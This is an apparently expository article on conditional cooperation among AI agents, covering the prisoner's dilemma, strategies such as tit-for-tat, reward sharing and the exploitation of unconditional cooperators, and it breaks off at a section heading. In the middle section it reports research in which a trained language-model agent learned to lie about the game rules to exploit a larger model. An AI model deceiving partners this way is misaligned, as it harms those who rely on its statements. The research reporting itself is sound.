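# Conditional cooperation in artificial agents: why always cooperating falls short, and what reward sharing can do

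## What is a social dilemma, and what does it mean to cooperate conditionally?

A social dilemma is a situation in which each party gains by acting selfishly, but all do worse if everyone acts selfishly than if everyone cooperates. Two software agents can face one when they act for different owners. Suppose two researchers share a computing budget that is too small for both of their job queues, and each has told an agent to get as much done overnight as it can. Agent A has a low-priority job ready to run and must decide whether to hold it back so that agent B can finish an urgent one. Waiting would hurt A's owner a little and help B's owner a lot, and the roles may well switch later in the night.

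Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, built a larger version of this setting, in which 4 to 16 researchers each had an agent and all the agents drew on one overnight budget. The teams achieved less than a single agent that served every researcher at once, and the same was true in three other settings (a clinic's calendar, a queue for merging code, and group orders and bookings). In the bigger teams, most agents never acted and nobody took charge of ranking the jobs, so much of the shortfall looks like poor coordination rather than selfishness. The result therefore doesn't measure a social dilemma, though the setting is still a useful example.

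A social dilemma is awkward because nobody is in charge. Qian, Fang and Li (2026), in *MPAC*, use "principal" for the person or organisation that an agent acts for and answers to. In their example, two engineers have coding agents that can edit the same files. One agent sets out to patch a bug in the login code while the other starts rewriting that code to remove duplication. A single principal could decide which change goes first, but here neither engineer has authority over the other's agent or can assume that it has compatible goals or reports honestly.

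Always cooperating is safe in a team with one owner and one goal, because no member can gain at another's expense. Suppose the robots in a warehouse all receive the same score, based on how many parcels the warehouse ships. A robot that stops to clear another's path loses nothing, since the extra parcels count towards its own score too. Such teams can still have other problems. For example, a shared score doesn't show which robot earned it, so some robots may learn to idle. A small change to the rewards can also make exploitation possible. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a football team whose players start to receive a bonus for each goal they score. Before the bonus, a player could count on a teammate to pass whenever that was best for the team, but now the teammate might prefer to shoot.

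Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative Agents*, a unit of an online course, suggests that most people and companies would rather have an assistant that protects their own interests than one that serves the common good. This is a guess, not a survey result, but it's hard to argue with. A deployed agent is therefore likely to meet agents that serve other people's interests. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), developers do not currently train language-model agents for strategic dealings with competing or hostile agents.

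### The prisoner's dilemma

The standard model of the choice that A and B face is the prisoner's dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed puzzles of this form at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker supplied the name and the story, in which a prosecutor tempts two prisoners to inform on each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* also gives a version without crime, which is closer to the case of the two agents. Two people, Bill and Rose, own one cap each, his blue and hers red, and each likes the other's colour better. Each must choose whether to keep their cap or give it away. Each is better off keeping it, whatever the other does. Yet both would be happier if they swapped caps than if both kept their own.

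An agent "cooperates" when it takes the action that helps the group but lowers its own payoff, and "defects" when it takes the selfish action. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) uses the payoffs below. Each cell lists agent A's payoff first.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

*Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2023) builds the game in this table from a single choice, which makes the table easier to read. Each agent starts with 1, and both choose at the same time whether to keep it (defect) or give it up so that the other agent receives 3 (cooperate). If both cooperate, each gives up 1 and receives 3, which leaves 3. A lone defector keeps its 1 and receives 3, for a total of 4, while the lone cooperator gives up its 1 and receives nothing, which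 leaves 0.

The four payoffs have traditional names. When both agents cooperate, each gets the reward, R = 3, and when both defect, each gets the punishment, P = 1. When only one defects, the defector gets the temptation, T = 4, and the cooperator gets the sucker's payoff, S = 0. Any game with T > R > P > S is a prisoner's dilemma. For repeated play, researchers usually add the condition that 2R > T + S (here 6 > 4), so that two agents can't do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by cooperating throughout.

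In game theory, an action is dominant if it is an agent's best choice whatever the others do. Defecting is dominant here. If B cooperates, A gets 4 by defecting and 3 by cooperating, and if B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices from which no agent can gain by changing its own choice alone. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium in this game. Social welfare measures how well the group does as a whole, most simply as the sum of everyone's payoffs. That sum is 6 when both cooperate, 4 when one does and 2 when neither does. Each time an agent switches from cooperating to defecting, it raises its own payoff by 1 and lowers the group's total by 2.

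Not every social dilemma is this harsh. In the prisoner's dilemma two separate motives push towards defection, and Du and colleagues call them greed (T > R, so it pays to exploit a cooperator) and fear (P > S, so it is worse to cooperate alone than to join in defecting). The other two classic dilemmas each have only one of them:

- In a stag hunt there is fear without greed. If the lone defector's payoff in the table fell from 4 to 2.5, an agent sure of its partner would gladly cooperate, and only doubt about the partner would hold it back.
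- In chicken there is greed without fear. If the lone cooperator's payoff rose from 0 to 1.5, mutual defection would be the worst outcome for both, and an agent would do best to give way to a partner that was certain to defect.

### Strategies for a repeated game

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, neither agent can respond to what the other does. If the same two agents play repeatedly, each can base its move on what happened in earlier rounds. A strategy for the repeated game is a rule that specifies a move for every possible history of play. Four simple strategies cover most of the important cases.

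| Strategy | First round | Later rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Always defect | Defect | Defect |
| Tit-for-tat | Cooperate | Copy the other agent's previous move |
| Grim trigger | Cooperate | Cooperate until there has been any defection, then defect for good |

An agent that always cooperates, whatever the others do, is an unconditional cooperator. Tit-for-tat and grim trigger are conditional cooperators, since they go on cooperating only while the other agent does. If a partner defects once in round five and then returns to cooperating, tit-for-tat defects in round six and then cooperates again, while grim trigger never cooperates with that partner again. If two agents both play grim trigger and are likely enough to meet again, neither gains by defecting, so they can keep cooperating.

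In *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, Wolfe and Plotkin (2026) measure how conditional an agent's cooperation is when its strategy depends only on the previous round. Their measure, the degree of reciprocity, is the probability that the agent cooperates after its partner has cooperated minus the probability that it cooperates after its partner has defected. Tit-for-tat scores 1, the maximum. Always defect and always cooperate both score 0, because an agent following either strategy makes the same move whatever its partner does, which gives the partner no reason to cooperate.

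The measure also shows why an agent can be hard to test. Two tit-for-tat players cooperate and earn 3 points each in every round, just as two unconditional cooperators do, so an observer could not tell the pairs apart unless somebody defected.

An agent can also condition its cooperation on something other than its own history with a partner, such as how the partner has treated others or a promise that the partner cannot break. The agent is a conditional cooperator if it cooperates only while others do, or while it has reason to expect that they will.

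### Why selfish learners usually end up defecting

Programmers could easily write tit-for-tat into an agent by hand for a game with two moves. For richer tasks, they usually use reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its policy. The policy is the rule that gives each possible action a probability, based on what the agent observes. Over many games, training makes the actions that led to high reward more likely and the others less likely. A selfish learner is trained only on its own reward. In self-play, an agent trains with copies of itself, so they all improve or get worse together.

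Two selfish learners playing the game above start with nearly random policies. Against a partner that picks at random, cooperating earns 3 half the time and 0 the other half, an average of 1.5. Defecting earns 4 or 1, an average of 2.5. So both agents learn to defect more often. As each agent's partner becomes less cooperative, both actions earn less, but defecting still earns exactly 1 more than cooperating, so the agents keep shifting towards it. Eventually both always defect. If one of them then tries cooperating for a round, it gets 0 instead of 1, and training makes it less likely to cooperate again.

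Repetition ought to help, since a strategy like tit-for-tat would punish defection, but at first no agent is playing such a strategy. Wolfe and Plotkin show that, in the long run, a unit of extra cooperation lowers an agent's payoff by 1 and raises it by 3 times the partner's degree of reciprocity. Extra cooperation therefore benefits the agent only if that degree is above one third, and for a partner that chooses at random it is zero. In *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, Baker (2020) reports that a learner does learn to cooperate if its partner already plays tit-for-tat, but that learners training against each other tend to slide into defection before either has met a partner that responds to its actions.

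*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) gives two general reasons why selfish learners fail to cooperate. First, a repeated game has many equilibria, and selfish learning doesn't favour the good ones. Second, standard learning methods assume a fixed environment, but the most important part of each agent's environment is another agent that keeps changing. In the paper's 100-round prisoner's dilemma, agents trained only against other learners collapsed into mutual defection.

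Language models have this problem too, even though their training data includes a great deal about human decency. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) used ordinary reinforcement learning to train several models that initially tended to cooperate, each on its own reward. The models drifted towards greedy play in all three games tested.

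Selfish agents that learn together usually fail to cooperate, but not always. According to *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026), a pair of learners may settle into high cooperation, low cooperation or complete defection, depending on the settings of the learning method. Large populations can also behave differently from pairs. Still, a designer who trains selfish agents together has little reason to expect cooperation.

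The agents don't have to be very selfish, either. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe two agents that jointly provide a service, each choosing a quality from 0 to 7. The quality of the service is the lower of the two numbers. Both agents receive that quality as their payoff, and the agent that chose the lower number also receives a bonus of 4, which they split if they tie. At 7 and 7, both receive 9. But an agent that drops to 6 receives 10, after which the other does better by dropping to 5, and so on. The only equilibrium is 0 and 0, where each receives 2. Typical selfish learning methods end up there, even though both agents care mostly about the quality of the service.

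Outside of toy games, cooperating is rarely a single move, so researchers also study sequential social dilemmas, in which cooperating is a course of behaviour over many actions. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) uses a simulated orchard where seven agents pick apples, and each apple gives its picker a reward of 1. Apples grow back faster where more of them remain, and a patch that the agents strip bare never recovers. Cooperating means repeatedly leaving apples on the trees, even though other agents may be taking them.

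### Two ways of sharing rewards

If selfish rewards lead learners to bad outcomes, one remedy is to change the rewards. Reward sharing is any rule that makes one agent's reward depend partly on another's. Its two forms are easy to confuse because the same arithmetic can describe both.

In reward transfer, agents actually hand over part of what they earn, usually under a binding agreement. Willis and colleagues give the example of villagers who log a common forest and sign a contract to give one another a fixed part of their timber. A villager who cuts too many trees keeps less of the proceeds and also loses a share of what the neighbours would have cut later. The contract changes the villagers' incentives without making them any kinder.

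In shared-reward training, the designer trains an agent on a mix of its own and others' rewards, but rewards are not shared once the agent is in use. Piche and colleagues describe the simplest variant, in which every agent learns to maximise the sum of all the agents' rewards. Baker used a subtler one, in which the amounts that agents shared varied randomly from game to game during training and sharing stopped for the test. After such training, an agent faces the original dilemma with the same incentive to defect, and whether it cooperates depends only on the policy it learned. That policy might be to cooperate with anyone, or only with those who cooperate back.

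## What goes wrong when an agent always cooperates?

An agent that cooperates with anyone can be exploited, and it gives its partners no reason to treat it well. It can also help defectors spread through a group that would otherwise have kept them out, and it may behave unpredictably the first time a partner defects. The evidence is better for some of these problems than for others.

### Exploitation

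Suppose two agents play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used so far (4, 3, 1 and 0). The table gives their total scores, starting with the score of the agent on the left.

| | Always cooperate | Tit-for-tat | Always defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 30, 30 | 30, 30 | 0, 40 |
| Tit-for-tat | 30, 30 | 30, 30 | 9, 13 |
| Always defect | 40, 0 | 13, 9 | 10, 10 |

Against a defector, an unconditional cooperator earns nothing in any round, while the defector earns 4 each time. Tit-for-tat limits the damage by losing only the first round. After that, both agents defect and earn 1 per round, so the match ends 13 to 9 in the defector's favor. Tit-for-tat will always finish behind a defector. García and Traulsen (2025) point out in *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* that it can't win any match, because it never defects more often than its partner.

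An unconditional cooperator loses more when defectors are more common. If one partner in ten always defects and the others cooperate, it averages 27 points per match, while tit-for-tat averages 27.9. If half of them defect, the averages are 15 and 19.5. An owner whose agent rarely meets a defector therefore gains little by switching it to tit-for-tat. The switch matters much more to the defector, which earns 40 points per match against an unconditional cooperator but only 13 against a tit-for-tat player.

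Piche and colleagues tested how trained language models fare in a richer game, Trust-and-Split. In each round, two players divide ten coins. Each player privately receives a hand (rock, paper or scissors), and each coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. The players exchange messages and then simultaneously state how many coins they want. If the requests add up to ten or fewer, both players get what they asked for. Otherwise the game splits the coins in proportion to the requests. Both players see each other's hands and requests before the next round.

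The pair earns the most when both players are honest about their hands and the one with the losing hand asks for no coins. Each player then averages 50 points per round. If both always ask for all ten coins, they get five each and average 27.5 points. When a player with the losing hand asks for none and its partner asks for all ten, the player gives up 5 points and the partner gains 50. Agent A likewise gives up a little to help agent B a lot when it holds back its low-priority job.

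The researchers trained a small open-weight model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, by self-play with two different rewards. Players rewarded only for their own points learned to report their hands honestly and then ask for all the coins. Players rewarded for the sum of both players' points learned to cooperate, and earned 49.9 points each with one another. When the researchers paired the two kinds of agent, the cooperators earned 17.5 points and the selfish agents earned 50.6.

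Two selfish agents earn 27.5 each, so the cooperators would have done better by being selfish too. By exploiting them, the selfish agents earned barely more than cooperators earn with each other (50.6 against 49.9), while the cooperators lost about two-thirds of their income.

Most of this follows from the summed reward, which counts a partner's point as much as the agent's own. If a greedy partner has the winning hand, giving it all the coins still produces the highest sum, so training gives the agent no reason to hold any back. The same thing happened in a simpler game without messages, where the researchers programmed the cooperator directly instead of training it. The cooperator earned 68.3 and the defector it played earned 141.7, while two defectors playing each other earned 82.5 each.

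A model can also be easy to exploit even if it wasn't trained to be generous. Piche and colleagues trained a selfish Qwen agent against a fixed GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open-weight model from OpenAI. The Qwen agent did badly for about 50 training steps, but then its rewards rose while those of GPT-OSS-120B fell. Sometimes it lied about the rules. When it held scissors against rock, it would claim that scissors beat rock and that it therefore valued the coins more. GPT-OSS-120B accepted this and asked for less.

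So part of the problem was gullibility. An agent that meant to cooperate only with honest partners would lose coins in the same way if it couldn't recognise a lie. The experiment was small, with three training runs against GPT-OSS-120B and one against GPT-5 Nano, and the GPT-5 Nano run gave a similar result. Both models date from 2025 and ran with low reasoning effort, so the results are limited evidence of how easily a stronger model would fall for the same tricks. The method is still worrying, because it needs only repeated games against a fixed opponent, and anyone can set those up with a model whose weights are public.

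### No reason to cooperate in return

An agent's strategy also determines what its partner gains by cooperating. Against an unconditional cooperator, a selfish partner earns 40 by always defecting and 30 by always cooperating, so defecting is its best reply. Against tit-for-tat, it earns 13 by always defecting, 20 by defecting in every other round, and 30 by always cooperating.

A partner that knows round ten is the last can do slightly better by cooperating nine times and then defecting. It earns 31, because tit-for-tat has no round left to respond. When the partner doesn't know which round is last, and another round is likely enough, cooperating throughout is the best reply.

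Learning agents respond to these incentives. Piche and colleagues trained agents to reciprocate, and a selfish learner that faced them ended up cooperating with them. People are harder to predict, since many cooperate with strangers even when it costs them money.

*Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) studied how people treat a cooperative machine in nine experiments with almost 2,000 participants. They played economic games online for real money, each against either a person or an AI agent. In the Trust game, the first player can end the game at once, which gives both players 30 points, or trust the second player. The second player then chooses between 70 points each and 100 for itself with nothing for the first player.

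People in the first role trusted the AI about as often as they trusted another person (78% and 74%). Of those in the second role, 75% returned a person's trust, but only 34% returned the AI's. In a one-round prisoner's dilemma, 49% cooperated with a person and 36% with the AI. Participants mostly expected the AI to be as cooperative as a person, so distrust doesn't explain the difference.

The researchers also tested whether people just wanted to beat the machine. They used a stag hunt, where a player who defects against a cooperator earns more than the partner but less than by cooperating. People cooperated with the AI almost as often as with a person (80% and 86%, not a significant difference). They took advantage of the machine when they could earn more by doing so. In another game, the partner took a risk to benefit the participant, with nothing extra to gain for itself. 43% of participants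 repaid this kindness when the partner was a person and 22% when it was an AI, and those who exploited the AI felt less guilty than those who exploited a person.

However, none of the participants faced an agent that they knew would always cooperate. The AI agents copied the choices of earlier human players, including their defections, and the participants read that developers were designing the AI to reason much as people do. Each game happened only once, so nobody had to fear retaliation. The experiments show that people return kindness less to a machine than to a person, but they didn't test whether people would return more to a machine that retaliated.

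The effect isn't universal, either. Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, repeated two of the games with 600 people in Japan and compared the results with those from the earlier participants in the United States. When Japanese participants played second in the Trust game, 56% returned the AI's trust and 66% returned a person's, a difference that could be due to chance. In the prisoner's dilemma, they cooperated with the AI and with people at almost the same rate. Participants in the United States felt bad about exploiting people but not machines, while participants in Japan reacted similarly to both. How much people exploit a cooperative machine may therefore depend a good deal on what they think they owe it.

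*LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports a more direct test, an experiment with 1,152 people. Participants played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, each with a new partner, and exchanged messages before every choice. Some played with humans and others with language-model agents that had one of three personas. The "cooperative" agents tried to help the human and cooperated almost every time. The "fair" agents weighed their own payoff against the group's, with slightly more weight on their own, and occasionally broke a promise to cooperate. The "selfish" agents considered only their own payoff.

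When people knew what kind of partner they had, they cooperated with the fair agents about as much as with other people. They cooperated significantly less with the cooperative agents, by about half a standard deviation, and even less with the selfish agents. So the cooperative agents, which cooperated almost unconditionally, got less cooperation from people than the fair agents, which sometimes put themselves first.

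Wang and colleagues point to what participants believed about one another as the reason. Those who met fair agents expected most other participants to cooperate with them. Among those who met cooperative agents, some expected others to return the agents' generosity and some expected others to exploit it. The incentives in the table can't be the reason, because every round brought a new partner, so a fair agent couldn't punish anyone who had defected against it earlier.

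### How unconditional cooperators let defectors in

The harm described so far falls mainly on the agent that always cooperates, but unconditional cooperators can also make things worse for a group of conditional cooperators. This argument comes from evolutionary game theory, which studies how strategies spread through a population when agents tend to copy those that earn more.

In a large group where everyone plays tit-for-tat in ten-round matches, a lone defector earns 13 per match while everyone else earns 30, so it attracts no imitators. A lone unconditional cooperator earns 30 like everyone else. Its strategy has no advantage or disadvantage, so the number of unconditional cooperators rises and falls by chance. Biologists call this neutral drift.

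If unconditional cooperators happen to exceed about 63% of the group, a new defector earns more on average than the 30 points everyone else gets, because it earns 40 against each unconditional cooperator and 13 against each tit-for-tat player. Others copy it and defection spreads. Tit-for-tat can later recover, because its players earn 30 from each other. With these payoffs, tit-for-tat does better than defection once its players make up about 6% of the group.

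*Evolutionary Cycles of Cooperation and Defection* (Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak, 2005) found this cycle in a model of a finite population where agents occasionally switched strategy at random. The population moved from defection to tit-for-tat, then to unconditional cooperation, and back to defection. García and Traulsen simulated a group of 20 agents with the same four payoffs as in the table. Much of the time, the group was a mixture of tit-for-tat players and unconditional cooperators, so everyone cooperated. This lasted until drift produced enough unconditional cooperators for defectors to invade.

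In practice, unconditional cooperators may have an advantage over tit-for-tat players. *Limit Cycles Sparked by Mutation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Toupo, Rand and Strogatz, 2015) gives two reasons. Tit-for-tat takes more effort, since an agent has to observe and interpret its partner's last move. It also handles mistakes badly. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, they take turns retaliating from then on, and each averages 2 points per round instead of 3. Between two unconditional cooperators, the accident would affect only one round.

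In a model by Toupo and colleagues, if playing tit-for-tat lowers a player's payoff even slightly, unconditional cooperators replace the tit-for-tat players, and defectors then take over permanently. When players sometimes change strategy at random, a substantial amount of cooperation can survive as the population keeps cycling between strategies, but only for some combinations of payoff loss and rate of random change.

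The drift may do less damage than this account suggests. Imhof and colleagues found that the population could spend almost all of its time at tit-for-tat, despite the repeated collapses. But García and Traulsen object that a model with two cooperative strategies and only one selfish one favours cooperation from the start. When they added every other strategy that responds to a partner's last move, cooperation fell modestly.

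The application to artificial agents is an analogy. If all the agents on a trading platform cooperate, their owners may choose whichever agents are cheaper to run, even if those agents can't retaliate. The owners may not notice a problem until someone brings in an agent that defects.

### Agents that have never met defection

Baker raises a different objection, about training. Agents in use will meet uncooperative people and uncooperative agents trained by malicious or careless developers. If an agent met only cooperation in training, its designers have no guarantee of how it will respond to defection. It might keep cooperating, or it might do something that helps nobody.

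The scores from Trust-and-Split fit this objection. An agent that followed the cooperative rule exactly, asking for all ten coins with a winning hand and none with a losing one, would average 25 points against a partner that always asked for everything. The partner would average 52.5, for a total of 77.5. The trained cooperators earned 17.5 and their selfish partners 50.6, for a total of 68.1. So the cooperators fell short even on the combined score, which they had learned to maximise. The partner's unfamiliar behaviour is a likely cause, though the scores alone aren't enough to rule out others.

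The objection is strongest for agents that learn from scratch in a game, as Baker's did. A language model is trained on many accounts of betrayal and revenge before its first game, so defection is hardly new to it. But the relevant form of defection may still be new, such as an honest message followed by a demand for every coin.

### When helping everyone works better

The best evidence in favour of unconditional cooperation comes from a model of a mixed population of people and AI agents. *Discriminatory or Samaritan* (Booker, Miranda and colleagues, 2023) compares two kinds of AI in a one-round prisoner's dilemma. Samaritan AI cooperates with everyone. Discriminatory AI can tell what a person is about to do, and it cooperates with cooperators and defects against defectors. The AI agents never change their strategy, while the people sometimes copy others.

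A person deciding whether to copy someone compares that person's average earnings with their own. The chance of copying is 1 / (1 + e^(−β × gap)), where the gap is how much more the other person earns and β, the intensity of selection, sets how much earnings matter. When β is 0, the chance is one half whatever the gap. When β is large, people almost always copy those who earn more and almost never copy those who earn less.

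A defector gets 4 points from a Samaritan and a cooperator gets 3, so defecting keeps its 1-point advantage. Samaritans raise cooperation only by being copied. At β = 0.1, a defector who looks at a Samaritan copies it 47.5% of the time, even though cooperating earns fewer points. Samaritans never copy anyone, so they push steadily towards cooperation. At β = 5, the chance of copying falls to 0.7%, and people exploit the Samaritans instead.

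Discriminatory AI cooperates with cooperators and defects against defectors, so defectors in this setting can't learn to cooperate by imitating it. It encourages cooperation only through payoffs, since a cooperator earns 3 from it and a defector earns 1. If it makes up more than a third of the population, cooperators earn more overall than defectors. That advantage has a large effect under strong selection and almost none under weak selection, which is why the ranking of the two designs flips.

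In the authors' calculations for 100 people, Samaritans produced more cooperation under weak selection and Discriminatory AI produced more under strong selection. The share of AI in the population matters as well. For a very large population with the payoffs above, the equations of Booker and colleagues give these long-run percentages of people who cooperate:

| AI share of population | Intensity of selection (β) | With Samaritan AI | With Discriminatory AI |
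|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.1 | 100% | 0% |
| 20% | 1 | 15% | 0% |
| 20% | 5 | under 1% | 0% |
| 40% | 0.1 | 100% | 100% |
| 40% | 1 | 39% | 100% |
| 40% | 5 | under 1% | 100% |

Discriminatory AI fails completely if there is too little of it, however much attention people pay to earnings. Samaritans, which always cooperate, can transform a population when they make up a much smaller share of it, but only if people pay little attention to earnings.

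The model supports a real case for unconditional help, but some of its assumptions favour one kind of AI or the other. The main results assume that discriminatory AI reads people's intentions perfectly, which helps it. The model also helps the Samaritans by keeping them in the population however little they earn. A charity or a government might accept low earnings, but the owner of a personal assistant probably wouldn't, since the owner would bear the losses. The model also doesn't show how strongly real people follow earnings. In experiments by Karpus and colleagues, American participants often took the money when a machine was generous, but those experiments measured a single choice, and role models would need time to have an effect.

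Later work has mostly found the same pattern. *Emergence of cooperation in the one-shot Prisoner's dilemma* (Zimmaro, 2024) reports the same reversal, and adds that cooperation increases when people can recognise an AI and ignore its earnings when deciding whether to copy it. In the equations, with 40% Samaritans and β = 5 between people, copying AI agents this way raises human cooperation from under 1% to about a third.

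*Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents* (2026) extends the comparison to bargaining, where proposers make offers and receivers decide how low an offer to accept. Samaritan proposers at best made human proposers fairer, and under strong selection they had no effect. Discriminatory proposers led both human proposers and receivers to full fairness.

*Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) models a population in which people choose AI agents to act for them, and an unpopular kind of agent can disappear. Each person's preferences stay fixed during an interaction, but the mix of preferences in the population evolves. A moral AI can increase cooperation at first but make people with cooperative preferences rarer over time. Because those are the people who want a moral AI, it can eventually destroy the demand for itself.

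## When does the prospect of future help make cooperation pay?

A selfish agent has a reason to cooperate with a tit-for-tat partner only if the two are likely enough to meet again. The probability required depends on how much an agent gives up by cooperating and how much it gains when its partner cooperates. The calculation is simplest for grim trigger, a strategy that cooperates until its partner defects and then defects forever.

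Let w be the continuation probability, the chance after each round that the same two agents meet again. They always play round one, and they play round two with probability w, round three with probability w², and so on. On average they play 1 + w + w² + … = 1/(1 − w) rounds, which is ten if w = 0.9.

Suppose B plays grim trigger. If A always cooperates, it earns R in every round, for an expected total of R/(1 − w). If A defects at once, it earns T in round one. B then defects for good, so A can do no better than defect as well and earn P in each later round, of which it can expect w/(1 − w). Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when

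R/(1 − w) ≥ T + wP/(1 − w).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − w gives R ≥ T − w(T − P), and therefore

w ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With the payoffs used so far (T = 4, R = 3, P = 1), the threshold is (4 − 3)/(4 − 1) = 1/3. The threshold is the same in whichever round A considers defecting, because the future looks the same from every round as long as nobody has defected yet.

Cooperating in this game costs an agent 1 point and gives its partner 3. In the fraction, T − R is the cost, the point A saves by defecting while B cooperates, and T − P is the benefit, the 3 points a defecting A gets from B's cooperation. So the continuation probability must be at least the cost divided by the benefit. *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (Nowak, 2006) gives the same rule for tit-for-tat. If holding back a job costs A's owner one hour and saves B's owner ten, and B can do the same for A next time, a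 10% chance of meeting again is enough. Sharing rewards lowers the threshold further, since an agent then gains less by defecting.

At the threshold, however, cooperating does as well as defecting only if A is certain that B will reciprocate. Suppose A thinks that B plays either tit-for-tat or always defect, and A must choose between the same two strategies. If B always defects, A loses 1 point by starting with cooperation. If B plays tit-for-tat, A gains (3w − 1)/(1 − w) points by playing it too. On average, tit-for-tat does at least as well for A as always defecting only if the chance that B plays tit-for-tat is at least (1 − w)/(2w).

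| Continuation probability | Expected rounds | Chance of tit-for-tat needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1.5 | 100% |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 75% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 50% |
| 0.7 | 3.3 | 21% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 6% |

A designer can therefore use the condition of 1/3 to tell whether cooperation is possible, but not whether it is likely. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pooled data from many experiments in which people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas. People cooperated more where an equilibrium could support cooperation, but the existence of such an equilibrium wasn't enough to make them cooperate.

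### What happens when everyone knows the last round

All of this assumes that another round is always possible. If both agents know that round ten is the last, both defect in it, because defecting then can't hurt either of them later. Each can foresee this in round nine, and since nothing it does there will change round ten, it defects in round nine too. The same reasoning applies to round eight, and so on back to the start. This argument, called backward induction, works for any known number of rounds. To avoid it, *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of language models in social dilemmas, uses a weighted coin flip after each round to decide whether the match continues.

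People don't reason all the way back from the last round to the first. Embrey, Frechette and Yuksel (2017) found that participants who knew which round was the last learned to cooperate conditionally up to some round and to defect after it. With experience, pairs that had established cooperation defected earlier, so cooperation did unravel, but slowly.

Backward induction also requires each agent to be sure that the other is selfish and knows which round is last, sure that the other is sure of this, and so on. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that a very small departure from shared certainty about the number of rounds makes cooperation possible.

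Doubt about the other agent's character can also make cooperation pay. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, consider a match of known length in which B thinks A is selfish, except for a small probability, δ, that A can only play tit-for-tat. If a selfish A defects while B is cooperating, it reveals that it is selfish, because a tit-for-tat player would have cooperated. Backward induction then leads both to defect, and they earn 1 per round until the end. A therefore gains 1 point by defecting but loses any later points its reputation would have earned.

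With many rounds left, that reputation is valuable. B can cooperate until A first defects, then defect from then on. Over n rounds, this earns B 2n points more than mutual defection if A really plays tit-for-tat, and at most 1 point less if A is selfish. With δ at 10% and 100 rounds to go, B can expect to gain at least 19 points. A selfish A can get nearly as much by imitating tit-for-tat, since a tit-for-tat player never finishes more than 4 points behind its partner. A therefore keeps imitating tit-for-tat, and B cooperates.

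For the payoffs used here, the bound from Kreps and colleagues implies that the act ends no earlier than roughly 2 + 5/δ rounds before the end of the match, or about 52 rounds if δ is 10%. (This leaves aside equilibria that are worse for both agents than some other equilibrium.) The number doesn't depend on the length of the match. In a match of 1,000 rounds, the agents would cooperate for at least the first 940 or so, but the bound doesn't guarantee any cooperation in a match of ten rounds. The bound is loose. In an example where B is certain that A plays tit-for-tat, the formula allows for ten rounds of defection, but B would defect only in the last round.

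Even if B knows that A is selfish, but A isn't sure that B knows, A still has a reason to pretend otherwise and B has a reason to play along. Andreoni and Miller tested the reputation model experimentally in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* and found that it predicted people's behaviour well.

The weak point is the choice of tit-for-tat as the strategy that B suspects. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, showed that a theorist can get almost any of the very large set of outcomes possible in a game without a known end by picking a different kind of odd behaviour, while still giving it only a tiny probability.

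### Repetition allows almost anything

The folk theorem describes this set. It covers any average payoffs that the players could reach by some pattern of moves and that give each player more than the lowest payoff the others could force on it. If the players are likely enough to meet again, some equilibrium of the repeated game produces those averages. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent can always secure 1 point per round by defecting, so any feasible pair of averages qualifies if both are above 1.

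The simplest proof, which Fudenberg and Maskin credit to Friedman, uses the same threat as grim trigger. Everyone follows the agreed pattern until someone departs from it, and then they all play the single-round equilibrium forever, which in this game is mutual defection. The threat is credible because no agent can do better by cooperating once everyone else is defecting.

This argument doesn't require the pattern to be fair. Suppose B cooperates in every round while A cooperates only in every other round, and both will defect for good if either breaks the pattern. A averages 3.5 points per round and B averages 1.5. A exploits B in half of the rounds, but if B defects, it will get only 1 per round afterwards. With these payoffs, the pattern is an equilibrium once the continuation probability is above about 0.77. Two agents that meet ten times on average could easily be stuck in it.

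Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium, however likely the agents are to meet again. Willis and colleagues note in their work on reward transfer that repetition adds cooperative equilibria without removing the bad ones, and that the players may disagree about which cooperative equilibrium they want. Conitzer and Oesterheld call this the problem of equilibrium selection. An agent can't use the theorem to decide which equilibrium to play.

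For a designer, the theory's most important limit is that it explains why an agent that already reciprocates can keep a selfish partner cooperating, but not how two agents with no common expectations would start cooperating. The earlier experiments showed that selfish learners usually don't learn to cooperate.

### Mistakes and forgiveness

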